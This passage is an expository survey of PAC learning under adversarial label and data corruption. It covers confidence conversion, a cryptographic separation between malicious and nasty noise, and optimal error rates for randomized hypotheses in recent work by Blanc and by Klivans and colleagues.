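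Suppose the adversary could push the average error well above ε with probability δ. Blanc and colleagues consider a random group from a case where the adversary succeeds. If k is large compared with ln(1/δ), both the group's clean sample and its number of corrupted records have nearly their usual distributions. For example, if success required every group's clean sample to come from one particular half of all possible samples, its probability would be at most 2^(−k), which is much smaller than δ. An adversary facing a single run could therefore match samples and corruptions in the same way and push the expected error above ε, which contradicts the learner's guarantee.

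With the constants in the proof, keeping the increase in error to at most 0.05 takes about 8,300 groups for δ = 0.02 and 16,600 for δ = 0.0002. The number of groups grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, and the procedure works for both fixed-distribution and distribution-free learning. However, the final hypothesis must be randomized. Without this procedure, the conversion can produce a deterministic hypothesis, but the sample size is then polynomial in 1/δ.

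### Boosting and rerunning under nasty noise

The conversion works with any efficient distribution-free learner, so it extends both general methods to nasty noise. Smooth boosting still tolerates a rate of order η₀ε, where η₀ is the rate of malicious noise that the weak learner tolerates. Kearns and Li's method, which reruns a noise-free learner on batches of s examples, tolerates a nasty noise rate of order ε or ln(s)/s, whichever is smaller. The η that the conversion adds to the error is acceptable in both cases, because if the learner for malicious noise has error ε/2 and η is at most ε/2, the converted learner has error at most about ε.

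Rerunning was a problem under nasty noise because the uncorrupted batches might never include records from the night ferry. The converted learner works on a random part of a larger sample, so its clean batches are close to random samples of the travellers who don't take the ferry. Its hypothesis is accurate for those travellers, and the added η allows for errors on the ferry passengers, whose records are still missing.

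For parity functions, rerunning therefore tolerates nasty noise at a rate of order (ε/d) · log(d/ε), the same order as for malicious noise.

### A class that hides a key

The conversion and the confidence result do not depend on unproven assumptions. For fixed distributions, Blanc and colleagues prove a separation assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. The separation needs some unproven assumption because, if P equalled NP, ERM would run in polynomial time for every class whose rules are easy to evaluate, and the large gap would disappear.

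Under this assumption, for every constant r there is a class and a noise rate η such that, when inputs are uniformly distributed, an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

The inputs fall into two parts, which Blanc and colleagues call the key side and the value side. On the value side, the labels come from a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the secret key can compute this function, but its values look random to an efficient algorithm without the key. The key side contains the information needed to find the key, encoded as a string of bits called a codeword. Each bit has its own block of inputs, all labeled with that bit. With clean data, a learner can read off the codeword, compute the key and predict every label.

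The codewords contain very few 1s. Suppose a codeword has 10,000 bits, at most 100 of which are 1s. The official has about 100 records from each block, or about a million on the key side, and another million on the value side. The nasty adversary finds the 10,000 or so records from blocks whose bit is 1 and changes their labels to 0. This takes a noise rate of only 0.5 percent. Every record on the key side now has the label 0, whatever the codeword was, so the official learns nothing about the key.

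A malicious adversary at the same rate controls only about 50 of those 10,000 records and can't hide the rest. It can add records with false labels, but to make a bit uncertain, it has to add about as many as there are clean records in that block. The official knows D, so they know that each block should have about 100 clean records, all with the same label. If a block has about 100 records of each label, the official can't tell which label is true and marks the bit as unknown. The official never reads a bit wrongly, because the true label always appears about 100 times.

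In coding theory, a missing bit is called an erasure, and it is much easier to correct than a wrong bit. If the 1s make up at most a fraction p of each codeword, the code can cope with erasures in a fraction of nearly

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

of the positions. An efficient algorithm then finds a short list of codewords that agree with the remaining bits, and the official uses the value side to test which one is right. For p = 0.01, H(p) is about 8 percent. Erasing 800 bits takes some 80,000 false records, or about 4 percent of the sample, which is eight times the rate at which the nasty adversary succeeds.

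The ratio of the two rates is about H(p)/p, which is roughly log₂(1/p) + 1.4 for small p. It grows without limit as p shrinks, but slowly, reaching about 21 when one bit in a million is a 1. So in this construction, a large gap arises only at very small noise rates. The published proof uses a nasty noise rate of 2^(−8r) to obtain a ratio of r.

In the example, the key side contains half of the inputs, roughly as in the published proof. A learner that labels every key-side input 0 and guesses on the value side is therefore correct about 75 percent of the time. Giving the key side a smaller share of the inputs reduces this accuracy to 51 percent and lowers both noise rates in proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

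Blanc and colleagues take a random linear code and keep only the codewords with few 1s. A secret key should be uniformly random, but the messages behind these codewords no longer are. Blanc and colleagues therefore compute the key from the codeword and a short random seed with an extractor, a function that turns imperfect randomness into nearly uniform bits. The seed has only on the order of log d bits, so the learner can try every possible seed.

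The learner for malicious noise succeeds even if the adversary sees the whole sample in advance, so the gap comes from the nasty adversary's ability to choose which records to overwrite. This is consistent with the distribution-free equivalence, because if D produced only inputs from the value side, no efficient learner could learn this class even from clean data.

Blanc and colleagues call the class artificial. No such gap exists for halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, because the efficient learner of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart has error proportional to η even under nasty noise.

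### Ignoring contradictory examples

In the hidden-key class, contradictory examples help the learner because they show where the adversary has interfered. Many algorithms don't use this information. Blanc and colleagues call an algorithm ICE, for "ignores contradictory examples", if it first deletes pairs of examples with the same point but opposite labels until no such pair remains. Statistical-query algorithms that only estimate averages of the form E[g(x)y] correspond naturally to ICE algorithms, because a contradictory pair contributes g(x) − g(x) = 0.

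For ICE algorithms, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that can be tolerated is at most about a factor of two, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. If an efficient ICE algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η on some distribution, then for any constant c < 1/2, some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at rate cη on the same distribution, with almost the same error.

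A malicious adversary can use contradictions to delete clean examples. Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 10 of 1,000 examples. A malicious adversary can achieve the same result by adding 20 examples to the 1,000 clean ones. Ten are copies of the examples the nasty adversary would have removed, with the opposite labels, and the other ten are the nasty adversary's false examples. After the algorithm deletes the contradictory pairs, exactly the nasty adversary's sample remains. The malicious adversary therefore needs a noise rate of about 2 percent to imitate nasty noise at 1 percent.

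The malicious adversary must know the whole sample to carry out this imitation. The proof therefore begins with Blanc and Valiant's subsampling, which makes the learner robust to a malicious adversary with that knowledge.

If one-way functions exist, no conversion for ICE algorithms can do better than a factor of two in general. The proof again uses a hidden key, but with a code that can correct wrong bits as well as erasures. Suppose the key side makes up 1.2 percent of the inputs. A nasty adversary can replace half of the key-side records with contradictions of the other half. Each block then contains equally many records with each label, so a learner can get no information about the key from them. A nasty noise rate slightly above 0.6 percent therefore defeats every efficient learner.

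An ICE algorithm can still learn this class under malicious noise at a rate of 1 percent. At this rate, the adversary can add about 83 false records for every 100 clean ones on the key side. If the algorithm took a majority vote in each block, the adversary could make the bit wrong in about 83 percent of the blocks by adding one more false record than there are clean ones.

Blanc and colleagues' algorithm instead tosses a biased coin for each bit. The coin almost always gives the true bit if all the clean records in a block survive the deletions, and it is fair if nothing survives. To guarantee a wrong bit, the adversary must add twice as many false records as the block has clean ones, so on average it can make only about 42 percent of the bits wrong. The code still yields a short list of possible keys when just under half of the bits are wrong, and the value side again shows which key is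 right. As the key side's share of the inputs approaches 1 percent, the nasty noise rate needed to defeat every efficient learner approaches 0.5 percent, half the malicious noise rate that the ICE algorithm tolerates.

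## The smallest achievable error with randomized predictions

The minimum errors of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for nasty noise apply to hypotheses that always give the same point the same label. A randomized hypothesis may toss a coin each time it labels a point, so in effect it reports a probability. Randomizing halves the smallest achievable error under malicious noise. Under nasty noise, it reduces that error by a quarter, or by half if the learner knows the distribution D.

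### A coin toss at the disputed point

At a malicious noise rate of 10 percent, a deterministic hypothesis may misclassify the entire disputed ninth of travellers, an error of 11.1 percent. An official who tosses a fair coin for each of these travellers misclassifies half of them on average, whichever rule is true, so the expected error is 5.6 percent.

Averaged over the two rules, the coin is no better than always using the same label. It lowers only the worst-case error, which is the error a PAC guarantee bounds. The official must toss the coin again for each traveller, because a single toss used for all of them would give an error of 11.1 percent half the time, a failure probability far above δ.

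The remark by Kearns and Li that all their results also hold for randomized hypotheses is therefore wrong for their general limit of ε/(1 + ε). Their four-point proof requires any hypothesis that differs from the true rule on one of the points to have error at least ε. A randomized hypothesis can label v and x correctly and toss a fair coin for u and w, the points on which the two rules disagree. This hypothesis differs from both rules but misclassifies only a fraction ε/2 of the positive examples and ε/2 of the negative ones, so it succeeds at the noise rate that the theorem excludes.

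To repair the argument, let D give the disputed traveller probability 2ε instead of ε. A hypothesis that says "smuggler" with probability q then has error 2ε(1 − q) under one rule and 2εq under the other, and at least one of these is no smaller than ε. The adversary can balance the labels at a noise rate of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is the limit that *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives for randomized hypotheses. Put the other way round, no learner can guarantee an error below

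½ · η/(1 − η).

The remark is nearly right for learning from positive examples alone. In that construction all innocent travellers are of one kind, and the hypothesis may accept them with probability at most ε, so predicting with a fair coin doesn't help. Randomization raises the limit only from ε/(t − 1) to about ε/((1 − ε)(t − 1)).

### Half a mistake for each corrupted record

An error of ½ · η/(1 − η) corresponds to one mistake on the clean records for every two corrupted records. If the adversary controls 100 of 1,000 records, the hypothesis makes 50 mistakes on the other 900, an error of 5.6 percent.

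When the sample contains every kind of traveller many times, the official can meet this target for each kind separately. Suppose a port has 60 records labelled "smuggler" and 40 labelled "innocent", and let q be the probability that the hypothesis predicts "smuggler". If the travellers are smugglers, 40 records are corrupted, so the official may make up to 20 mistakes on the 60 clean ones, and q must be at least 2/3. If they are innocent, 60 records are corrupted, so the official may make up to 30 mistakes on the 40 clean ones, and q must be at most 3/4. Any q from 2/3 to 3/4 therefore works. Copying the label frequencies (q = 0.6) and always predicting the majority label (q = 1) both fall outside this range.

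Blanc credits the 1999 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues with the lower bound and with a learner that approaches it by memorizing labels. That learner needs more examples than there are possible inputs, and a hundred yes-or-no attributes already allow about 10³⁰ inputs. With a sample size linear in the VC dimension, the 1999 paper reached only

6/7 · η/(1 − η),

which is 9.5 percent at a noise rate of 10 percent. Its method also requires the solution of a difficult combinatorial problem and does not appear to be efficient even for classes with fast ERM. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether a learner could get from 6/7 to 1/2 with a reasonable number of examples, and expected that the answer would not come easily.

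### One condition for every candidate rule

In a preprint from April 2026, Blanc showed that it can. A learner with a moderate sample never sees most kinds of traveller, so it can't treat each kind separately. Blanc instead applies the allowance of half a mistake to each candidate rule c as a whole:

expected mistakes on records that fit c ≤ ½ · (number of records that contradict c).

The official can check this condition without knowing which records are corrupted. If it holds for every c in the class, it holds for the true rule, which fits all 900 clean records and contradicts at most the 100 corrupted ones. The hypothesis then makes at most 50 mistakes on the clean records.

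To prove that a suitable hypothesis always exists, Blanc turns the condition into a loss. Let all labels be +1 or −1, let y be the label received with x, and let H(x) be the probability that the hypothesis answers +1 minus the probability that it answers −1. The loss of H against c is the sample average of

c(x)y · (2 − H(x)y) − H(x)y.

This expression is four times the probability that the hypothesis gets the record wrong if the record fits c, and −2 if the record contradicts c. The condition therefore holds exactly when the loss is at most zero.

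The loss is linear in H and in c, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to a game in which the official picks a hypothesis and an opponent picks a rule to make the loss large. By the theorem, if the official can always keep the average loss at or below zero after learning the probabilities with which the opponent picks each rule, then some mixture of hypotheses has average loss at or below zero against every rule.

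These probabilities act as voting weights for the rules. Suppose rules with 60 percent of the total weight classify a traveller as a smuggler. If the recorded label is "smuggler", those rules match it and the other 40 percent contradict it, so the condition requires 0.6(1 − q) ≤ ½ · 0.4, or q ≥ 2/3. If the label is "innocent", the condition requires 0.4q ≤ ½ · 0.6, or q ≤ 3/4. These are the same limits as at the port with 60 and 40 records, but the rules can also vote on travellers who never appear in the sample.

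The hypothesis has to be simple enough to stay accurate on those unseen travellers. Following one randomly chosen member is simple but gives q = 0.6, which is too low. Blanc's hypothesis follows the majority of seven randomly drawn members with probability 16/19, and otherwise follows a single random member. For a 60–40 split this gives q = 0.693, and the same hypothesis meets the limits for every other split. When the committee is almost evenly divided, q has to move away from 1/2 twice as fast as the vote does, and majorities of three or five move it too slowly.

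Majorities of seven rules have a VC dimension within a constant factor of that of the original class, so a sample of order VC/ξ², apart from a term for δ, is enough for an error of ½ · η/(1 − η) + ξ. When ξ is below η, the best choice of a second parameter in Blanc's full theorem reduces the sample size to order VC · η/ξ², up to a logarithmic factor. This is almost optimal near the limit, since the 1997 paper proved that every class needs a sample of that order. For VC = 11, η = 0.1 and ξ = 0.01, VC · η/ξ² is 11,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

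The learner can find a good committee as follows.

1. Start with a committee that consists of any one rule.
2. Build the hypothesis from the current committee, and find the rule against which it has the greatest loss.
3. If this loss is at most ξ, stop. Otherwise give the rule a share 2/(t + 2) of the votes in round t, scale down the other shares, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a weighted form of ERM. The rule with the greatest loss is the one that fits the most total weight, where a record that the hypothesis always gets wrong has three times the weight of one it always gets right. Blanc shows that the procedure is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956, and that it takes on the order of 1/ξ rounds. Each round makes one call to an ERM oracle, a subroutine that performs ERM for the class. The whole learner is fast for symmetric functions, because ERM for them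 amounts to counting. For conjunctions and halfspaces, the oracle has to solve a problem that is intractable in the worst case.

### Why knowing the distribution helps against nasty noise

The same algorithm improves on ERM under nasty noise. If the adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 records, the hypothesis makes at most 50 mistakes on the remaining 900. It may also be wrong about all 100 removed records, for a total of up to 150 mistakes on the original sample, or an error of 3η/2.

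Blanc proves that no learner that must succeed on every distribution can do better, apart from a term that vanishes as the VC dimension grows. To illustrate the proof with customs records, suppose the true rule may be any list of guilty ports and η is 0.1. Ports A and B each account for 10 percent of travellers, and a thousand small ports share the other 80 percent. The adversary removes nearly all the records from B, so that B looks like another small port, and falsifies the few that remain. It uses the rest of its corruptions to add false records from A until A's two labels are equally common.

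The official sees that port A has conflicting labels and tosses a coin for its travellers, which adds 5 percentage points to the error. Port B is hidden among a thousand ports that all have consistent labels, so the official trusts its label and is wrong about everyone from there. This adds another 10 points, for a total error of 15 percent.

An official who knows D would notice that B's travellers are missing. Tossing a coin for both ports then gives an error of 5 + 5 = 10 percent, which is η. Blanc proves that a learner that knows D can always get as close to η as desired. No learner can guarantee an error below η. In the two-rule argument of Bshouty and colleagues, the disputed traveller has probability 2η, and even a fair coin is wrong about that traveller half the time, which gives an error of η.

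### How much corruption would each rule imply?

The algorithm for a known distribution computes, for each candidate rule c, the fraction of the sample that the adversary must have corrupted if c is the true rule. It then searches for a hypothesis whose error against each c is at most that fraction. For the true rule, the fraction is only about η, so the hypothesis's error against it is at most about η. The bound has to vary with c because a class may contain a rule and its exact opposite, and no hypothesis can have small error against both.

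To estimate the corruption that c implies, choose a set F of traveller types and compute

(share of records that contradict c or belong to F) − (probability of F under D).

In a clean sample labelled by c, no record contradicts c, so the two terms are nearly equal. One corrupted record raises the count by at most one, so any surplus is a lower bound on the corrupted share. The learner chooses F from a suitably simple family to make the surplus as large as possible. Klivans and colleagues call this estimate a corruption certificate.

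The set F helps detect deletions that don't show up in the labels. Suppose 3 percent of travellers arrive on the night ferry and the sample contains none of them. A rule that is right about everyone else then fits all the records, whatever it predicts for ferry passengers, so counting contradictions would not reveal the deletion. But if F contains everyone who does not take the ferry, it covers 100 percent of the records and only 97 percent of travellers, so the adversary must have replaced about 3 percent of the sample. Tossing a coin to predict the label of each ferry passenger gives an error of 1.5 percent, well below the roughly 3 percent that was replaced.

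Blanc again uses the minimax theorem to show that a good hypothesis exists, so we need only consider a known committee of rules. This time the hypothesis follows the committee's majority, and each rule has its own F, which may include a type of traveller with some probability.

If the committee calls a type "smuggler" by 60 to 40, the majority label is wrong for 40 percent of the rules. Let each rule on the majority side include this type in its F with probability 1/6, while the others leave it out. On average, 10 percent of the rules then include it. A received record of this type labelled "smuggler" contradicts 40 percent of the rules and falls into F for another 10 percent, while one labelled "innocent" contradicts 60 percent. Every record of this type therefore counts for at least 50 percent, whatever the adversary did to it. If all types split the committee this way, the average certificate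 is at least 50 − 10 = 40 percent, which is exactly the average error of the majority vote. The same calculation works for other splits and for any combination of them.

The final hypothesis is a mixture of majorities of order 1/ξ² rules, and the learner needs on the order of VC/ξ² labelled records. It doesn't need a formula for D if it has an unlabelled sample of order VC/ξ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, that the official can trust nobody has tampered with. But Blanc's search for the hypothesis is not efficient, even with an ERM oracle.

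### When the adversary can change only labels

Under agnostic noise and nasty classification noise, the smallest achievable error is also η for randomized hypotheses, half the 2η for deterministic ones. Both figures measure error against the true rule. ERM achieves η without randomization when error is measured against the received labels.

The learner doesn't need to know D here, because the points still come from it. The received labels differ from the true ones at rate η, so a hypothesis that reproduced them, including their frequencies at disputed points, would have error η. A limited sample doesn't reveal the labels of unseen points, but the hypothesis only has to agree with each candidate rule about as often as the received labels do. With 10 percent noise, the true rule agrees with 90 percent of the labels, so such a hypothesis agrees with the true rule about 90 percent of the time.

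Blanc points out that this is closely related to multiaccuracy, a requirement from algorithmic fairness research that predictions be unbiased on average within each of many overlapping groups. Blanc's learner for label noise uses on the order of VC/ξ⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and 1/ξ² ERM calls.

In general, a mixture of rules from the class itself cannot attain any of the randomized optima. Suppose there are ten equally busy ports, the travellers from exactly one port are all smugglers, and an adversary relabels them as innocent. Every traveller is now labelled innocent, and a hypothesis that labels everybody innocent has an error of 10 percent. Each of the ten candidate rules flags the travellers from one port, so a mixture of these rules always flags some port. If it flags the guilty port at most a tenth of the time, it misses at least 9 percent of travellers and wrongly flags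 at least as many, for an error of at least 18 percent. A majority vote of several different candidates labels everybody innocent, although no single candidate does.

Among learners that output deterministic hypotheses, empirical risk minimization (ERM) is optimal for malicious, nasty and agnostic noise. But Blanc proves that no single randomized learner is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise. The randomized learner that is optimal for malicious noise still guarantees an error of 3η/2 when the adversary changes only labels, which is lower than ERM's error.

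The table gives the errors for a noise rate of 10 percent, leaving out the excess error ξ.

| Noise and type of hypothesis | Error | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, deterministic optimum | η/(1 − η) | 0.111 |
| Malicious, randomized, 1999 result with a sample linear in VC | 6/7 · η/(1 − η) | 0.095 |
| Malicious, randomized optimum | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 0.056 |
| Nasty, deterministic optimum | 2η | 0.2 |
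| Nasty, randomized optimum for every distribution | 3η/2 | 0.15 |
| Nasty, randomized optimum for a known distribution | η | 0.1 |
| Agnostic, deterministic optimum | 2η | 0.2 |
| Agnostic, randomized optimum | η | 0.1 |

Randomization also raises the noise rate at which the guarantee becomes no better than guessing. For malicious noise this rate rises from one third to one half. For nasty noise it rises from one quarter to one third, or to one half if the learner knows D.

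Published papers contain the deterministic optima, the 6/7 result, and the lower bounds of ½ · η/(1 − η) and η. Blanc's preprint contains the proof that 3η/2 is unavoidable and the learners that attain the randomized optima with a number of samples linear in the VC dimension.

### Making the predictions deterministic again

An official can toss a coin for each type of traveller in advance and write down the results, instead of tossing coins on the spot. If the disputed 11.1 percent of travellers consists of 400 equally common types, the error is typically within 0.3 percentage points of 5.6 percent.

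The only obstacle is a type that is common on its own, which Blanc calls a heavy point. Blanc adds that a practical learner could memorize the labels of heavy points. Memorizing them works against ordinary errors, but not against an adversary that has balanced those labels.

### Reaching η efficiently

Blanc left open whether a learner that knows D could reach η in polynomial time with an ERM oracle. In a September 2026 preprint, Klivans and colleagues showed that it can. Their algorithm uses a long sequence of committees instead of searching for one good hypothesis.

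In each round, the current committee determines a majority-vote hypothesis and a set F for each rule, as in Blanc's proof. The hypothesis's error, averaged over the committee, is then at most the certificate plus a small allowance. The error for an individual rule may still exceed the certificate, and this excess is the rule's score for the round. The algorithm shifts votes towards rules whose scores have been high so far.

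This is a problem in online optimization, where a player must choose before learning how the round will be scored. Known methods guarantee that after T rounds, no fixed rule's total score exceeds the committee's by more than order T^(3/4). The committee's score is at most a small allowance above zero in every round, so the average score of any fixed rule exceeds that allowance by at most order T^(−1/4). This bound applies to the true rule, even though the learner never finds out which rule that is. The final hypothesis picks one of the T hypotheses at random for each traveller, and its error is at most η + ξ.

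The algorithm needs only one ERM call per round because it uses an online version of Frank–Wolfe. The number of rounds, T, is of order 1/ξ⁴, with a large constant. The published algorithm sets T to (300/ξ)⁴, which is 81 trillion for ξ = 0.1. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of VC/ξ² labelled points and VC/ξ⁴ unlabelled clean points. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions and ξ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labelled and a million unlabelled points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

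A second algorithm in the same preprint needs no oracle and covers classes with low-degree polynomial approximators. A polynomial replaces the committee, its sign is the hypothesis for the round, and a gradient step adjusts its coefficients. The learner also filters the sample, as the earlier algorithms with error 2η + ξ do. Filtering once at the start does not appear to be enough to reach η, so the new algorithm filters again in every round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. Repeated filtering does not use up the clean data because, apart from a small initial loss, the filter removes no more clean records than corrupted ones across all rounds.

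The general theorem requires approximators with a squared error of order ξ², which for a halfspace means a degree of order 1/ξ⁴. For Gaussian inputs, Klivans and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that a small change to a point rarely changes its label. The running time for a single halfspace is then

d^Õ(1/ξ²),

which is polynomial in d for any fixed ξ. No earlier efficient algorithm had achieved η + ξ even for Gaussian halfspaces.

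An earlier version of the preprint required sandwiching polynomials. Klivans and colleagues say that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed the proof that ordinary approximators suffice, and that they have fully verified it. When the inputs are uniform bits, their extension to approximators with small average absolute error relies on a result they say they have not checked, from a large collection of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in 2026. For Gaussian inputs, the extension uses an older theorem instead.
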